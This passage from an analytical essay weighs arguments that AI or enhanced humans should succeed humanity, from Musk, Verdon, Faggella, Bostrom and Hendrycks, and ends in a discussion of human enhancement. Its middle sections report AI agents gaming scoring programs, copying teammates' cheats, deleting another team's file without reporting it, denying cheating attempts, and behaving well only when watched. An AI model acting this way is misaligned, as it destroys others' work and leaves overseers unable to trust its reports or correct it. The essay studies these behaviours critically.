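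Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, has changed his tone about AI succeeding humanity. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he wrote in August 2014 that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then hands over control. On October 5, 2026, Musk wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions, including that of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

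Calling humanity a bootloader assumes that humans exist for the sake of what comes after them, because a bootloader exists only to start something else. The post makes this assumption even though it doesn't say that humans should disappear. People had lived on Earth for about 300,000 years before anyone built a computer, and they did not evolve in order to produce a successor.

Two weeks later, Musk gave a longer explanation to the biographer Walter Isaacson. In the Chinese version of the interview, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he says that AI could still threaten humanity's existence, but that no individual can stop the race, so he would rather take part and try to steer it than watch. Someone who expected the race to end badly could reason the same way, so the argument doesn't show that the result will be good. If enough people reason this way, they also help to create the race.

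Musk hopes that an AI built to seek truth and be curious about everything will value human civilization as an interesting product of evolution. It might then treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. But curiosity is not much protection, because scientists who kept chimpanzees in laboratories were also very curious about them.

### Does physics favor intelligence?

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts under the name Beff Jezos, helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to speed up AI development. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he derives the movement's aims from thermodynamics. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or sugar. Using it produces entropy, which roughly measures how far energy has spread into less useful forms, such as warmth. Verdon holds that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture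 more free energy and turn it into more entropy. Life does this by reproducing, and intelligence by finding new resources. He concludes that e/acc should follow "the will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations.

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who built on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* goes through it step by step. In a simple case, Crooks's result compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backward:

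P(backward) / P(forward) = e^(−Q/kT)

Q is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A 170-gram pool ball rolling at 2 meters per second has about 0.34 joules of energy, and friction turns all of it into heat. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so Q/kT is roughly 8 × 10¹⁹. The heat in the cloth could in principle push the ball back, but the chance is e^(−Q/kT).

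England used this relation to compare two states, B and C, that a system might reach from the same starting point. In words, his equation is

ln(P_B / P_C) = difference in closeness to equilibrium + difference in ease of reversal + difference in average dissipation + difference in consistency of dissipation

Dissipation here means work that an outside source does on the system and that ends up as heat. All else being equal, the state that dissipates more is more likely. Verdon's argument relies on that part of the equation, but the other three can outweigh it.

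The post tests the idea on a tree that stands on dark soil, in sunlight, behind a barrier that only radiation can cross. The tree turns sunlight into sugar and eventually into heat. Without the tree, the sunlight would warm the soil directly, and the total dissipation would be about the same, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage over bare ground. A forest absorbs more light than pale sand, but so does asphalt. Mercury, which is lifeless, takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth does.

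England's equation also applies only to systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive useful energy from outside. The Earth qualifies because it gets energy from the Sun, but as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no outside source of energy. England's work may help to explain how some kinds of order arise, but it doesn't show that the universe tends to produce intelligence.

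Verdon's standard also changes partway through his argument. He first says the universe favors turning free energy into entropy, but when he describes its "will", he says civilizations turn free energy into "utility", which depends on what people find useful. A forest fire does very well by the first standard, because it releases in hours energy that trees stored over decades, but it does badly by the second. A smart civilization might insulate its houses, which is useful but produces less entropy.

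Even if the physics were right, the conclusion would still need a premise about value. One reader, commenting on Verdon's notes, imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body will provide nutrients for new life. And if the laws of physics guaranteed the outcome, it would happen whether or not anyone supported it, so nobody would need a movement to speed it up.

Verdon also cites Fisher's fundamental theorem. He argues that because average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more, societies should keep variation high, let firms compete and avoid heavy regulation. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that average fitness rises at all, and firms that compete through advertising can end up no better off, like trees that grow taller to shade one another. Anyone who values variation should also worry about replacing eight billion different people with copies of a few machines.

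He tells readers not to fear "zombie" intelligence, meaning machines that think without feeling anything, because conscious forms would outcompete it. This argument is the weakest part of the notes. Bacteria have flourished for over three billion years, probably without feeling anything. Selection also removes traits a lineage doesn't need, as it did with the eyes of cave fish. If machines can do profitable work without experience, competition won't favor the ones that have it.

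One of Verdon's arguments does not depend on thermodynamics. He argues that life and intelligence are worth preserving, that they are at risk while they exist on only one planet, and that most of the universe's resources are elsewhere. Human bodies are poorly suited to space travel, so machines may have to carry intelligence to other stars. Many people would accept the first premise, but the argument supports sending machines into space, not giving them a claim to the Earth.

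### Is AI a major transition?

Sutton also calls AI "a major transition", the phrase Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used for events such as the origin of many-celled bodies. They were interested in new ways of storing and passing on information, and AI might well qualify as one, since a company can copy everything a system has learned to another machine in minutes.

According to Mills and colleagues, biologists have since narrowed "major transition" to mean the appearance of a new population of evolutionary individuals, which are units that reproduce and undergo selection as wholes. An invention doesn't qualify just by being important. AI systems could become such a population if they copied themselves with variations and competed to do so, but at present companies decide which systems to copy. People and machines could also become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination.

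*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes how such combinations form. Units that interact closely make up a group, selection begins to act on the group, and the group develops ways to share information, divide labor and limit conflict. The units tend to become simpler over time. Intelligent members may be more useful to the group, but simple ones are easier to control. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes, and most worker ants leave breeding to a queen. If humans became parts of a larger whole, biologists might call it a higher level of organization even though the humans in it had lost abilities and freedom.

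If machines simply replaced humans, the change would be like gray squirrels replacing red squirrels across much of Britain, which nobody counts as a major transition. In the transition that produced mitochondria, the bacteria were not replaced. They are still inside our cells, doing a job the cells need.

### Faggella and the horseshoe crab

Daniel Faggella, the founder of an AI research firm, wants humanity to create what he calls a worthy successor. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of one as a being that would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". A being can be more capable and better at surviving without mattering more, but "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from the other traits, and the definition gives no reason why it would.

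But Faggella supports his claim with the best argument in this group. A horseshoe crab may feel something when it finds food or when a gull turns it on its back. Humans also have friendship, music, jokes and mathematics, which no crab could have guessed were possible. It would be a strange coincidence if humans could have every kind of good experience that is possible. There may be goods as far beyond us as music is beyond the crab, and a mind that could enjoy them might have a better life than any human has ever had.

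This argument doesn't depend on how or when humans and crabs came to exist. It rests on the premise that conscious experience makes lives worth living, which many people already accept when they rank a human life above a crab's. Philosophers also take the conclusion seriously. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel notes that most philosophers put humans at the top, with "full moral status", and asks whether some beings could have a higher status.

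The argument shows that better lives than ours are possible, but not that the AI systems people are building will have them. Human pleasures depend on bodies, hormones and a long childhood among other people, and a system that develops differently may have no experiences at all. Faggella accepts that a machine without consciousness would not be a worthy successor, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. Asking the machines won't settle whether they are conscious, because a system trained on human writing can describe joy whether or not it feels any. A mind with a wider range of experience might also be able to suffer in ways that we can't.

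The British astronomer Martin Rees made his approval depend on the same condition in an episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, whose title includes the words "If they're conscious, we should step aside". Whether people would owe such beings their place is a separate question. The crabs did not have to step aside for humans. Their group is more than 400 million years old and still lives on the beaches, although it has gained nothing from human music and companies now bleed hundreds of thousands of the crabs a year to test vaccines for contamination.

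### New machines or transformed humans

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want to build independent AI systems to replace us from people who want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the second group because Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive.

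The distinction matters because the arguments support different successors. Moravec's hope of saving what people lose at death supports transforming humans, but not building machines unconnected to anyone now alive. Verdon explicitly distinguishes e/acc from transhumanism. Sutton's four reasons cover both, since he predicts succession by AI or by augmented humans. Faggella's argument favors neither, because it depends on what a mind can experience, not on where it came from.

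Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist", but the evidence doesn't fully support that label for some of the people named. Torres quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that digital minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits, and acknowledges that Amodei sees risks in this. Torres replies that ordinary humans would not last long beside posthumans, who would find them useless and in the way. That could happen, since people have wiped out many species, but people also spend money to protect pandas and old-growth forests. How posthumans would treat humans depends on the posthumans' values, which we can't infer from their abilities alone.

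### Why the idea spreads

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) offers one explanation for why people find these arguments attractive even though their quality is uneven. It treats ideas as things that vary, spread and compete. An idea can spread by relieving a tension in the people who hold it, whether or not it is true. Many AI developers know the arguments that their work could end in disaster, yet they want to think of themselves as good people. They may also dread becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side, and have learned from the last few centuries that new technology usually makes life better. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves the tension, because it lets them see themselves as heroes on the winning side who are bringing about a good future.

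Kulveit finds that the argument for AI as the next stage of evolution draws on older ideas, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against prejudice toward other species, the view of machines as humanity's children, and the belief that history has a direction. He notes that nearly every genocidal ideology has included that last belief.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't refute successionism, and Kulveit says he is setting aside whether successionism is true. The motive for a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and the same applies to the Victorian biologists who wanted to see progress in fossils. One commenter objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The commenter added that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI, and Kulveit replied that he had notes for one.

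The explanation does weaken any appeal to the number of experts who hold the view. Suppose that one in ten AI developers would become a successionist whether the view were true or false. Finding that one in ten has become a successionist is then no evidence either way.

The most useful counterargument in Kulveit's appendix is that successionists often defend the claim that some form of succession might someday be good, which is hard to deny, and then act as if they had shown that the successors we are likely to get, if nobody prevents it, will be good. Faggella's crab supports only the first claim. To support the second, someone would have to look at the systems companies are building now and at what makes one win out over another.

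## Would competition among AI systems produce better successors?

In the 1860s Alfred Marshall imagined machines evolving by natural selection. Companies build today's AI systems, which don't breed, then test them and decide which ones to keep. But both the companies and the systems they sell compete, so something like Marshall's process may be going on anyway. Whether it would lead to better successors depends on what makes a system spread.

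### Do AI systems evolve?

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. During most of a language model's training, a program adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time so that the model predicts text more accurately. This is more like one animal learning than a population evolving, since there is only one model and it has no offspring.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, is closer to selection. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring program grades them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more frequent. Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of its attempts at some coding tasks and works honestly in the rest. The scoring program passes every cheat but only half of the honest attempts. If each way of working spreads in proportion to how often it passes, the share of cheating after one round is

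(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 percent

and after four rounds it is 64 percent. The same arithmetic describes long legs spreading among wolves, with the scoring program as the selection environment. Real training is messier, and developers look for cheating and penalize it when they find it. But training rewards whatever the scorer passes, which may not be what the developers wanted. The habit can also spread to other behavior. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, mentions research from Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

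Developers provide another kind of inheritance. A company usually builds a new model with the code, data and methods that worked for the last one, and its rivals imitate whatever they can find out. Customers then help decide how many copies of each model run. But the copies are identical, so customers choose among a few dozen products rather than millions of slightly different individuals, and new variants appear only when a company releases them.

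AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can also pick up habits from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions, and they could cheat by submitting work that passed an automated check without properly doing the task. When the record was empty, 33 percent cheated in the first round, compared with 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely than those that had not to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70 percent compared with 32 percent). Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, so the habit spread partly through exposure and not only because cheating succeeded.

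AI systems evolve in the broad sense that Lewontin's conditions allow, but people do much of the selecting and can select for traits that natural selection would never favor.

### Choosing the standard

Darwin opened the *Origin* with pigeon breeders, and AI development resembles breeding more closely than it resembles evolution in the wild. Researchers successfully bred guppies for larger brains, even though those fish had fewer young.

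Breeders must wait for a useful variant to be born, but engineers can make changes they have reason to think will help. A natural lineage has to survive every generation, whereas a developer can tolerate a version that works badly for six months if it leads to a better one. Developers can also discard a design and start again, which evolution cannot do. Whales, for example, still have lungs because they descend from land mammals.

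Progress is therefore possible by a standard that people choose in advance. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians typically spent weeks on the research behind a single problem, and a computer can check each answer. When the test came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. It also solved the only problem that had defeated every earlier model. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

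The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because Epoch found errors in it and in June 2026 corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. These corrections explain little of the rise. At launch, models had solved three problems in all their attempts combined, which is only about 10 percent of the 31 unchanged problems even if all three were among them. The 97.6 percent is OpenAI's own figure, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. But LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* ranks another OpenAI model first, apparently with 100 percent, in a run that Epoch did itself on September 29.

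In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared models on Epoch's indexes when Astra was new. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The ability to solve hard mathematical problems is worth having, so Astra's record is progress by that standard, but Astra isn't an improvement in every respect.

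Developers can also design for good conduct, such as honesty or restraint. After some of its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, tested without the safeguards that protect the public version, did so 48 percent of the time, and that Astra never did. OpenAI wrote the test and reported the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

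Competition can prevent better successors from emerging. A company that holds its AI systems to a standard that customers won't pay for may lose to one that doesn't, and if the first company closes, its standard disappears too.

### Bostrom's two bleak futures

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two futures in which unchecked competition might stop evolution from producing things worth caring about, even as technology and intelligence continue to advance. People tend to assume that evolution will keep producing such things because it has already produced thinking, feeling creatures.

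In one of Nick Bostrom's scenarios, people have moved their minds into computers. Someone who is slow at arithmetic buys a module that does it better. People then buy modules for planning, negotiating and writing, because standard parts made by specialists work better than their own abilities. Eventually the modules trade directly with one another and no complete minds are left. The economy might be far more intricate than ours yet contain no one whose life could go well or badly. In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared such a world to "a Disneyland without children".

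This scenario depends on the efficient arrangements being unconscious, and nobody knows whether they would be. Competition could remove consciousness if it is just one way of getting the work done, but not if it comes with any sufficiently intelligent system, because removing it would then mean removing the intelligence too.

In Bostrom's other scenario, beings remain conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Humans spend a lot of time on music, jokes, dancing, games and gossip. Bostrom suggests some of these evolved because they are hard to fake. A person who is ill or badly fed can't dance all night, so dancing shows potential partners and allies that the dancer is healthy. Beings who could inspect one another's code would not need such displays. The fittest way of life might then be ceaseless, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

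A small calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that half of all agents, measured by the resources they own, spend some of their income on things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship or music. Bostrom calls agents of this sort eudaemonic, after the Greek word for flourishing. Their resources grow by 10 percent a round. The other half reinvest everything and grow by 15 percent. After n rounds, the eudaemonic agents' share of all resources is

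share = 1.10ⁿ / (1.10ⁿ + 1.15ⁿ)

Their share falls to 9.8 percent after 50 rounds and 1.2 percent after 100, though nobody has attacked them or taken anything from them. By Sutton's standard, whoever wins ought to win, so their rivals deserve the future even if none of those rivals enjoys any of it.

After 50 rounds, however, the eudaemonic agents own about 117 times as much as at the start, so the world contains far more friendship and music than before, though as a much smaller share of everything. But if total resources can't grow and the agents' shares change in the same way, the eudaemonic agents have only about 2 percent of their original holdings left after 100 rounds. They might no longer be able to pay for the energy they run on.

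The calculation also assumes that enjoyment never brings any practical benefit. Among humans it often does, because rested people make fewer mistakes and friends help one another in bad times. The calculation assumes that the gap in growth rates stays at five percentage points. If enjoyment reduced growth only from 15 percent to 14.9 percent, the eudaemonic agents would still have 47.8 percent after 100 rounds, though their share would keep shrinking. Finally, it assumes that nobody intervenes and that no agent changes its behavior in response to the trend.

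### Would selection favor selfish AI?

Bostrom's agents do not directly harm one another. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects worse. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures and lets the most successful systems spread. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they will pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

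He illustrates this with a story about companies that give their agents goals and limits. Most tell their agents not to break the law. A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything the others can, and can also commit profitable crimes when nobody is looking, so it earns more. Other companies adopt agents like it or fall behind. Meanwhile people check the agents' work less and less, because it is usually fine and checking is slow. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, perhaps many generations within minutes, and the original programmers' intentions hardly matter. This can happen without any developer wanting a selfish agent. Some developers building kind agents wouldn't be enough to prevent it, since in his view less kind agents would outcompete them.

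The argument from extra options assumes that others will treat an agent the same whatever options it has. They may not, and then having more options can hurt it. A bank will prefer a cashier who can't open the safe, and a customer may pay more for an agent that won't lie. Wheat and dogs have spread across the world by being useful to humans, and as long as people decide which AI systems to copy, being useful and trustworthy helps a system get copied.

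Hendrycks can answer that seeming trustworthy works just as well as being trustworthy. A cuckoo chick gets fed because the host bird can't tell it from its own young. Customers can reward only the honesty they can check, and in his story people have stopped checking. So his first premise depends on how much people go on inspecting and choosing, and is a prediction about institutions more than about biology.

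Natural selection doesn't always favor selfishness. Animals help relatives who share their genes, return favors, and help others when a good reputation benefits them. Hendrycks discusses these forms of cooperation and doubts that they would protect people from AI. Returning favors works between parties who need each other, but advanced AI systems might gain more from dealing with one another than with us. Helping relatives wouldn't protect us either, because an AI system's closest relatives are its copies. For now, though, AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so both sides have something to trade.

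### Taxes, cooperation and patience

Neither Hendrycks nor Bostrom claims that the outcome is certain. Hendrycks recommends carefully designing agents' motivations, restricting what agents can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Bostrom thinks the remedy may have to change what makes agents successful.

The growth example shows how a tax could do this. If the fast-growing agents paid a tax of 4.35 percent of their holdings each round, their growth would fall from 15 to 10 percent, and the eudaemonic agents would keep their half. The tax could be lower if the government gave the proceeds to the eudaemonic agents. Human societies already do something similar when they ban child labor or limit working hours, so that employers who treat people decently don't lose out to those who don't.

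The tax would be hard to apply to everyone. Suppose it covers 99 percent of the economy, but the untaxed 1 percent keeps growing by 15 percent a round. After about 103 rounds, the untaxed agents own as much as everyone else combined. For this reason, Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination. He calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton", and thinks it could take many forms, including a democratic world government, a stable alliance of powers or a moral code that enforces itself. A singleton could stop a destructive race, but it would have no rival to correct it if it were cruel or mistaken.

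Cooperation on a smaller scale can also close the gap. If eudaemonic agents trust one another enough to do without guards and lawyers, they might save more than the five points of growth they give up for enjoyment. This works only if they can recognize one another and keep out impostors, which the bacteria ruined by cheaters could not do.

Unlike trees competing for light, the agents might also see the problem coming. Carl Shulman's 2012 blog post "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading" argued that agents who care about happiness could put growth first and convert their resources to happiness later. In the example, if they reinvested everything for 100 rounds, they would still own half of everything at the end and could then start making music. This would keep them from being outgrown, but it works only if the race ends, everyone can tell when it has ended,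 and 100 rounds of pure work haven't changed what the agents want.

These replies all depend on someone having the power to carry them out, and that power shrinks over time. The eudaemonic agents control half of the economy at the start and could insist on a tax or a treaty, but after 100 rounds they control about a ninetieth.

### Does intelligence bring better goals?

People who expect AI successors to be morally better often base this on the successors' intelligence rather than on competition among them. They think a mind much cleverer than ours would see that cruelty is wrong as easily as it sees that 7 is prime.

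Bostrom argued against this in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He calls the two "orthogonal" because either can vary without the other, like the axes of a graph. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. A machine could have superhuman skill of this kind and use it to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand that people find this pointless, but that would matter to it only if it affected how many paperclips it could make.

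The thesis resembles Hume's view that people can't work out what to want by reason alone. It implies that clever machines with terrible goals are possible, but not that they are likely. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the models' goals won't be a random draw from all possible goals.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Many add that people find such truths by reasoning, much as they do in mathematics. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that a careful reasoner can see that, from an impartial standpoint, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. They think evolution can't explain this belief away, since caring equally about strangers would hardly have helped our ancestors leave more children. If they are right, a better reasoner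 should see this truth more clearly.

The realist's argument that more intelligent successors would behave better requires that reason can discover moral truths and that the successors care about those truths enough to act on them when other goals conflict. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motive to avoid it, but that motive can be weak. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60 percent of ethicists rated regularly eating meat as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the non-philosophers.

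Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the thesis without assuming that moral truths exist. They argue that a system able to outwit humanity at everything would have to be able to think about anything, including its own goals, so a mind that never asks whether paperclips are worth making isn't generally intelligent. This is a fair objection to the idea of a brilliant machine that can't consider the question. But a machine that does consider it may still keep its goal, because it has to judge the goal by some standard, and if it ultimately cares only about paperclips, the goal will meet that standard.

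Neither side has proved its case. Moral realists might be right that moral truth exists and can be discovered, and that some minds would be motivated by it. But anyone who plans to hand over power on that basis relies on several unproven philosophical claims and on one about how a particular machine works.

### Which agents cheat?

Researchers can count how often an AI system cheats, though nobody can measure whether it has found moral truths. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a file store that several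 teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

These are some of the results, which Faisal and Gray Swan report:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
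| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The more capable models appear to behave better. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as the older Opus 5. The figures are rough, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but a margin of that size could not explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table.

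Other tests found different patterns. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks with clear limits, and every model it analyzed tried to cheat some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The American standards agency NIST describes a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more, the opposite of Gray Swan's pattern. That study used coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so any pass proved cheating. But passing this way takes skill, so some of the increase may reflect ability rather than willingness to cheat.

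According to AISI, cheating depends on the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, as well as on capability. This fits all three results. The companies with the strongest models may also have worked hardest against cheating, which would produce Gray Swan's pattern even if intelligence hadn't made any model more honest. This also eases Hendrycks's concern somewhat, because the companies that lead in capability have sold agents that cheat less. Competition hasn't prevented this so far and may have encouraged it, since customers don't want agents that delete their files.

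A moral realist could still say that the models haven't yet reasoned far enough. But none of this supports the hope that better conduct comes automatically with greater intelligence.

### What good conduct on a test shows

A model's cheating rate depends on the setting. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 security tasks with three versions of the instructions. Under the strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four models, however, cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the testing system, so the instructions changed how models cheated as well as how often.

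An agent's neighbors also affect whether it cheats. In Vaid's largest experiments, which linked 256 agents in a network, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Those agents would have seemed nearly honest if tested one at a time.

The reasons behind the behavior are even harder to establish. An agent might refrain from cheating because it cares about honesty, because training punished cheating whenever the scorer noticed it, or because it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose 99 percent of agents that care about honesty would pass a test, and so would 95 percent of those that behave only when watched. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the chance that an agent cares about honesty from 50 to just 51 percent.

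Asking the agents whether they cheated doesn't help much. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to their attempts at cheating, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI uses "cheating" without implying intent to deceive. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it.

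Someone who hires an agent to tidy up files has little reason to care why it behaves well, because they are paying for the behavior and a person can check the work. But a successor that had taken over humanity's leading place might face nobody able to check its work or switch it off. Every test so far has measured how AI systems behave while people can still do both.

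## Would enhanced humans be superior or only different?

A successor to humanity could also descend from it, if people changed their own bodies and minds enough. Transhumanists have hoped for this since Julian Huxley's day. They propose enhancement, which means changes intended to raise human capacities beyond the normal range rather than to cure disease. Many people reply that evolution has tuned the eye, the immune system and the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so tampering with them will probably do harm.

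It is reasonable to doubt that we can improve the human body. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe note that doctors often fail even to repair the body, which ought to be easier than improving one that works. But natural selection shaped the body to leave descendants in past environments, and people may now want something else from it.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

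In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg propose testing an enhancement by asking why, if it would be good for us, we haven't already evolved that way. If we have no answer, we should suspect a hidden drawback. A good answer removes one reason to expect harm, but not every reason.

The trade-offs may have changed. A bigger or more active brain burns more energy, which was dangerous when food was scarce but matters little when food is plentiful. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal, but surgeons can now deliver babies by cesarean section.

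People may also value something that doesn't raise fitness. New pleasures soon wear off, perhaps because ancestors who stayed contented stopped striving and left fewer children. A drug that made happiness last might therefore lower fitness but still be good for the person who took it.

In other cases, evolution may have been unable to produce a beneficial trait. No animal can grow a titanium skeleton. A small appendix gets infected more often than a large one, so selection may be unable to remove it gradually, even if having none would be best. Evolution is also slow. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a variant that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 to half of the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years.

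### An attention drug and an Alzheimer's gene

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate for attention deficit disorder, and some healthy people take it to concentrate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people didn't evolve to concentrate that well because a hunter absorbed in one task could miss a predator. An office worker can safely ignore the rest of the room, so stronger concentration may now be an improvement. The case for modafinil, which keeps people awake, is weaker because sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does.

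Passing the test doesn't show that a drug works. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults methylphenidate, modafinil or a related stimulant before a set of hard puzzles. People on the drugs spent longer and made more moves, but their solutions were slightly worse.

The test also applies to the APOE gene. One version, ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but seems to protect small children from diarrhea. Where water was dirty, that protection could outweigh an illness that strikes after most people have finished having children. Clean water makes the protection less important, and people value health in old age, which selection only weakly favors. Replacing ε4 therefore passes the test on two grounds, though it might still harm children who lack clean water. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculate that changing ε4 to the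 protective ε2 version would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's from 5 percent to 2.9 percent.

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan think this kind of test still gives evolution too much credit. In *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011), they reject the comparison of natural selection to a master engineer. Selection can't plan ahead, and it often works through early death and suffering. They argue that these limits keep unguided evolution from securing much of what people rightly value, including their own survival. On their view, a trait isn't necessarily good for us just because it evolved, and deliberate genetic change could do better.

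They also argue that a trait's history is only indirect evidence of what will happen if someone alters it, so they would rather study what a gene does in a developing body. Bostrom and colleagues reply that they use their test to find the places where evolution falls short, and that someone who overrates evolution will reject some good changes, not accept bad ones. This is only partly right, because it is easy to invent a plausible story about life on the savannah, and someone who believed a wrong one could approve a harmful drug. But both sides want caution and would give more weight to detailed knowledge of how the body works.

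### Sickle cells and malaria

People with two copies of the sickle-cell variant have a painful and often fatal blood disease. People with one copy are usually healthy and resist malaria better than people with none. If people with no copies have a fitness of 1 − s compared with those who have one, and people with two copies have a fitness of 1 − t, the variant settles at a share of

q = s / (s + t)

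Suppose that, because of malaria, people without the variant have 10 percent fewer surviving children than people with one copy, and that people with two copies have none. The variant's frequency then settles at 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. About 17 percent of babies have one copy, and 0.8 percent have two copies and therefore the disease. Without malaria, people without the variant no longer have this disadvantage, and selection slowly removes the variant.

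Sickle-cell trait is an advantage in a malarial region of Nigeria but not in Norway. A family that moves from Nigeria to Norway no longer benefits from the trait, but its children can still inherit sickle-cell disease.

Evolution can't give everyone exactly one copy of the sickle-cell gene, because a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. Bostrom and colleagues point out that parents could use genetic screening to choose embryos with one. That would protect every child from malaria and sickle-cell disease, but it would also make the whole next generation carriers. If two of them conceived without screening, their child would have a one-in-four chance of having sickle-cell disease. If a vaccine then eliminated malaria, the whole population would still carry this risk but no longer benefit from the gene.

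### How much can embryo selection do?

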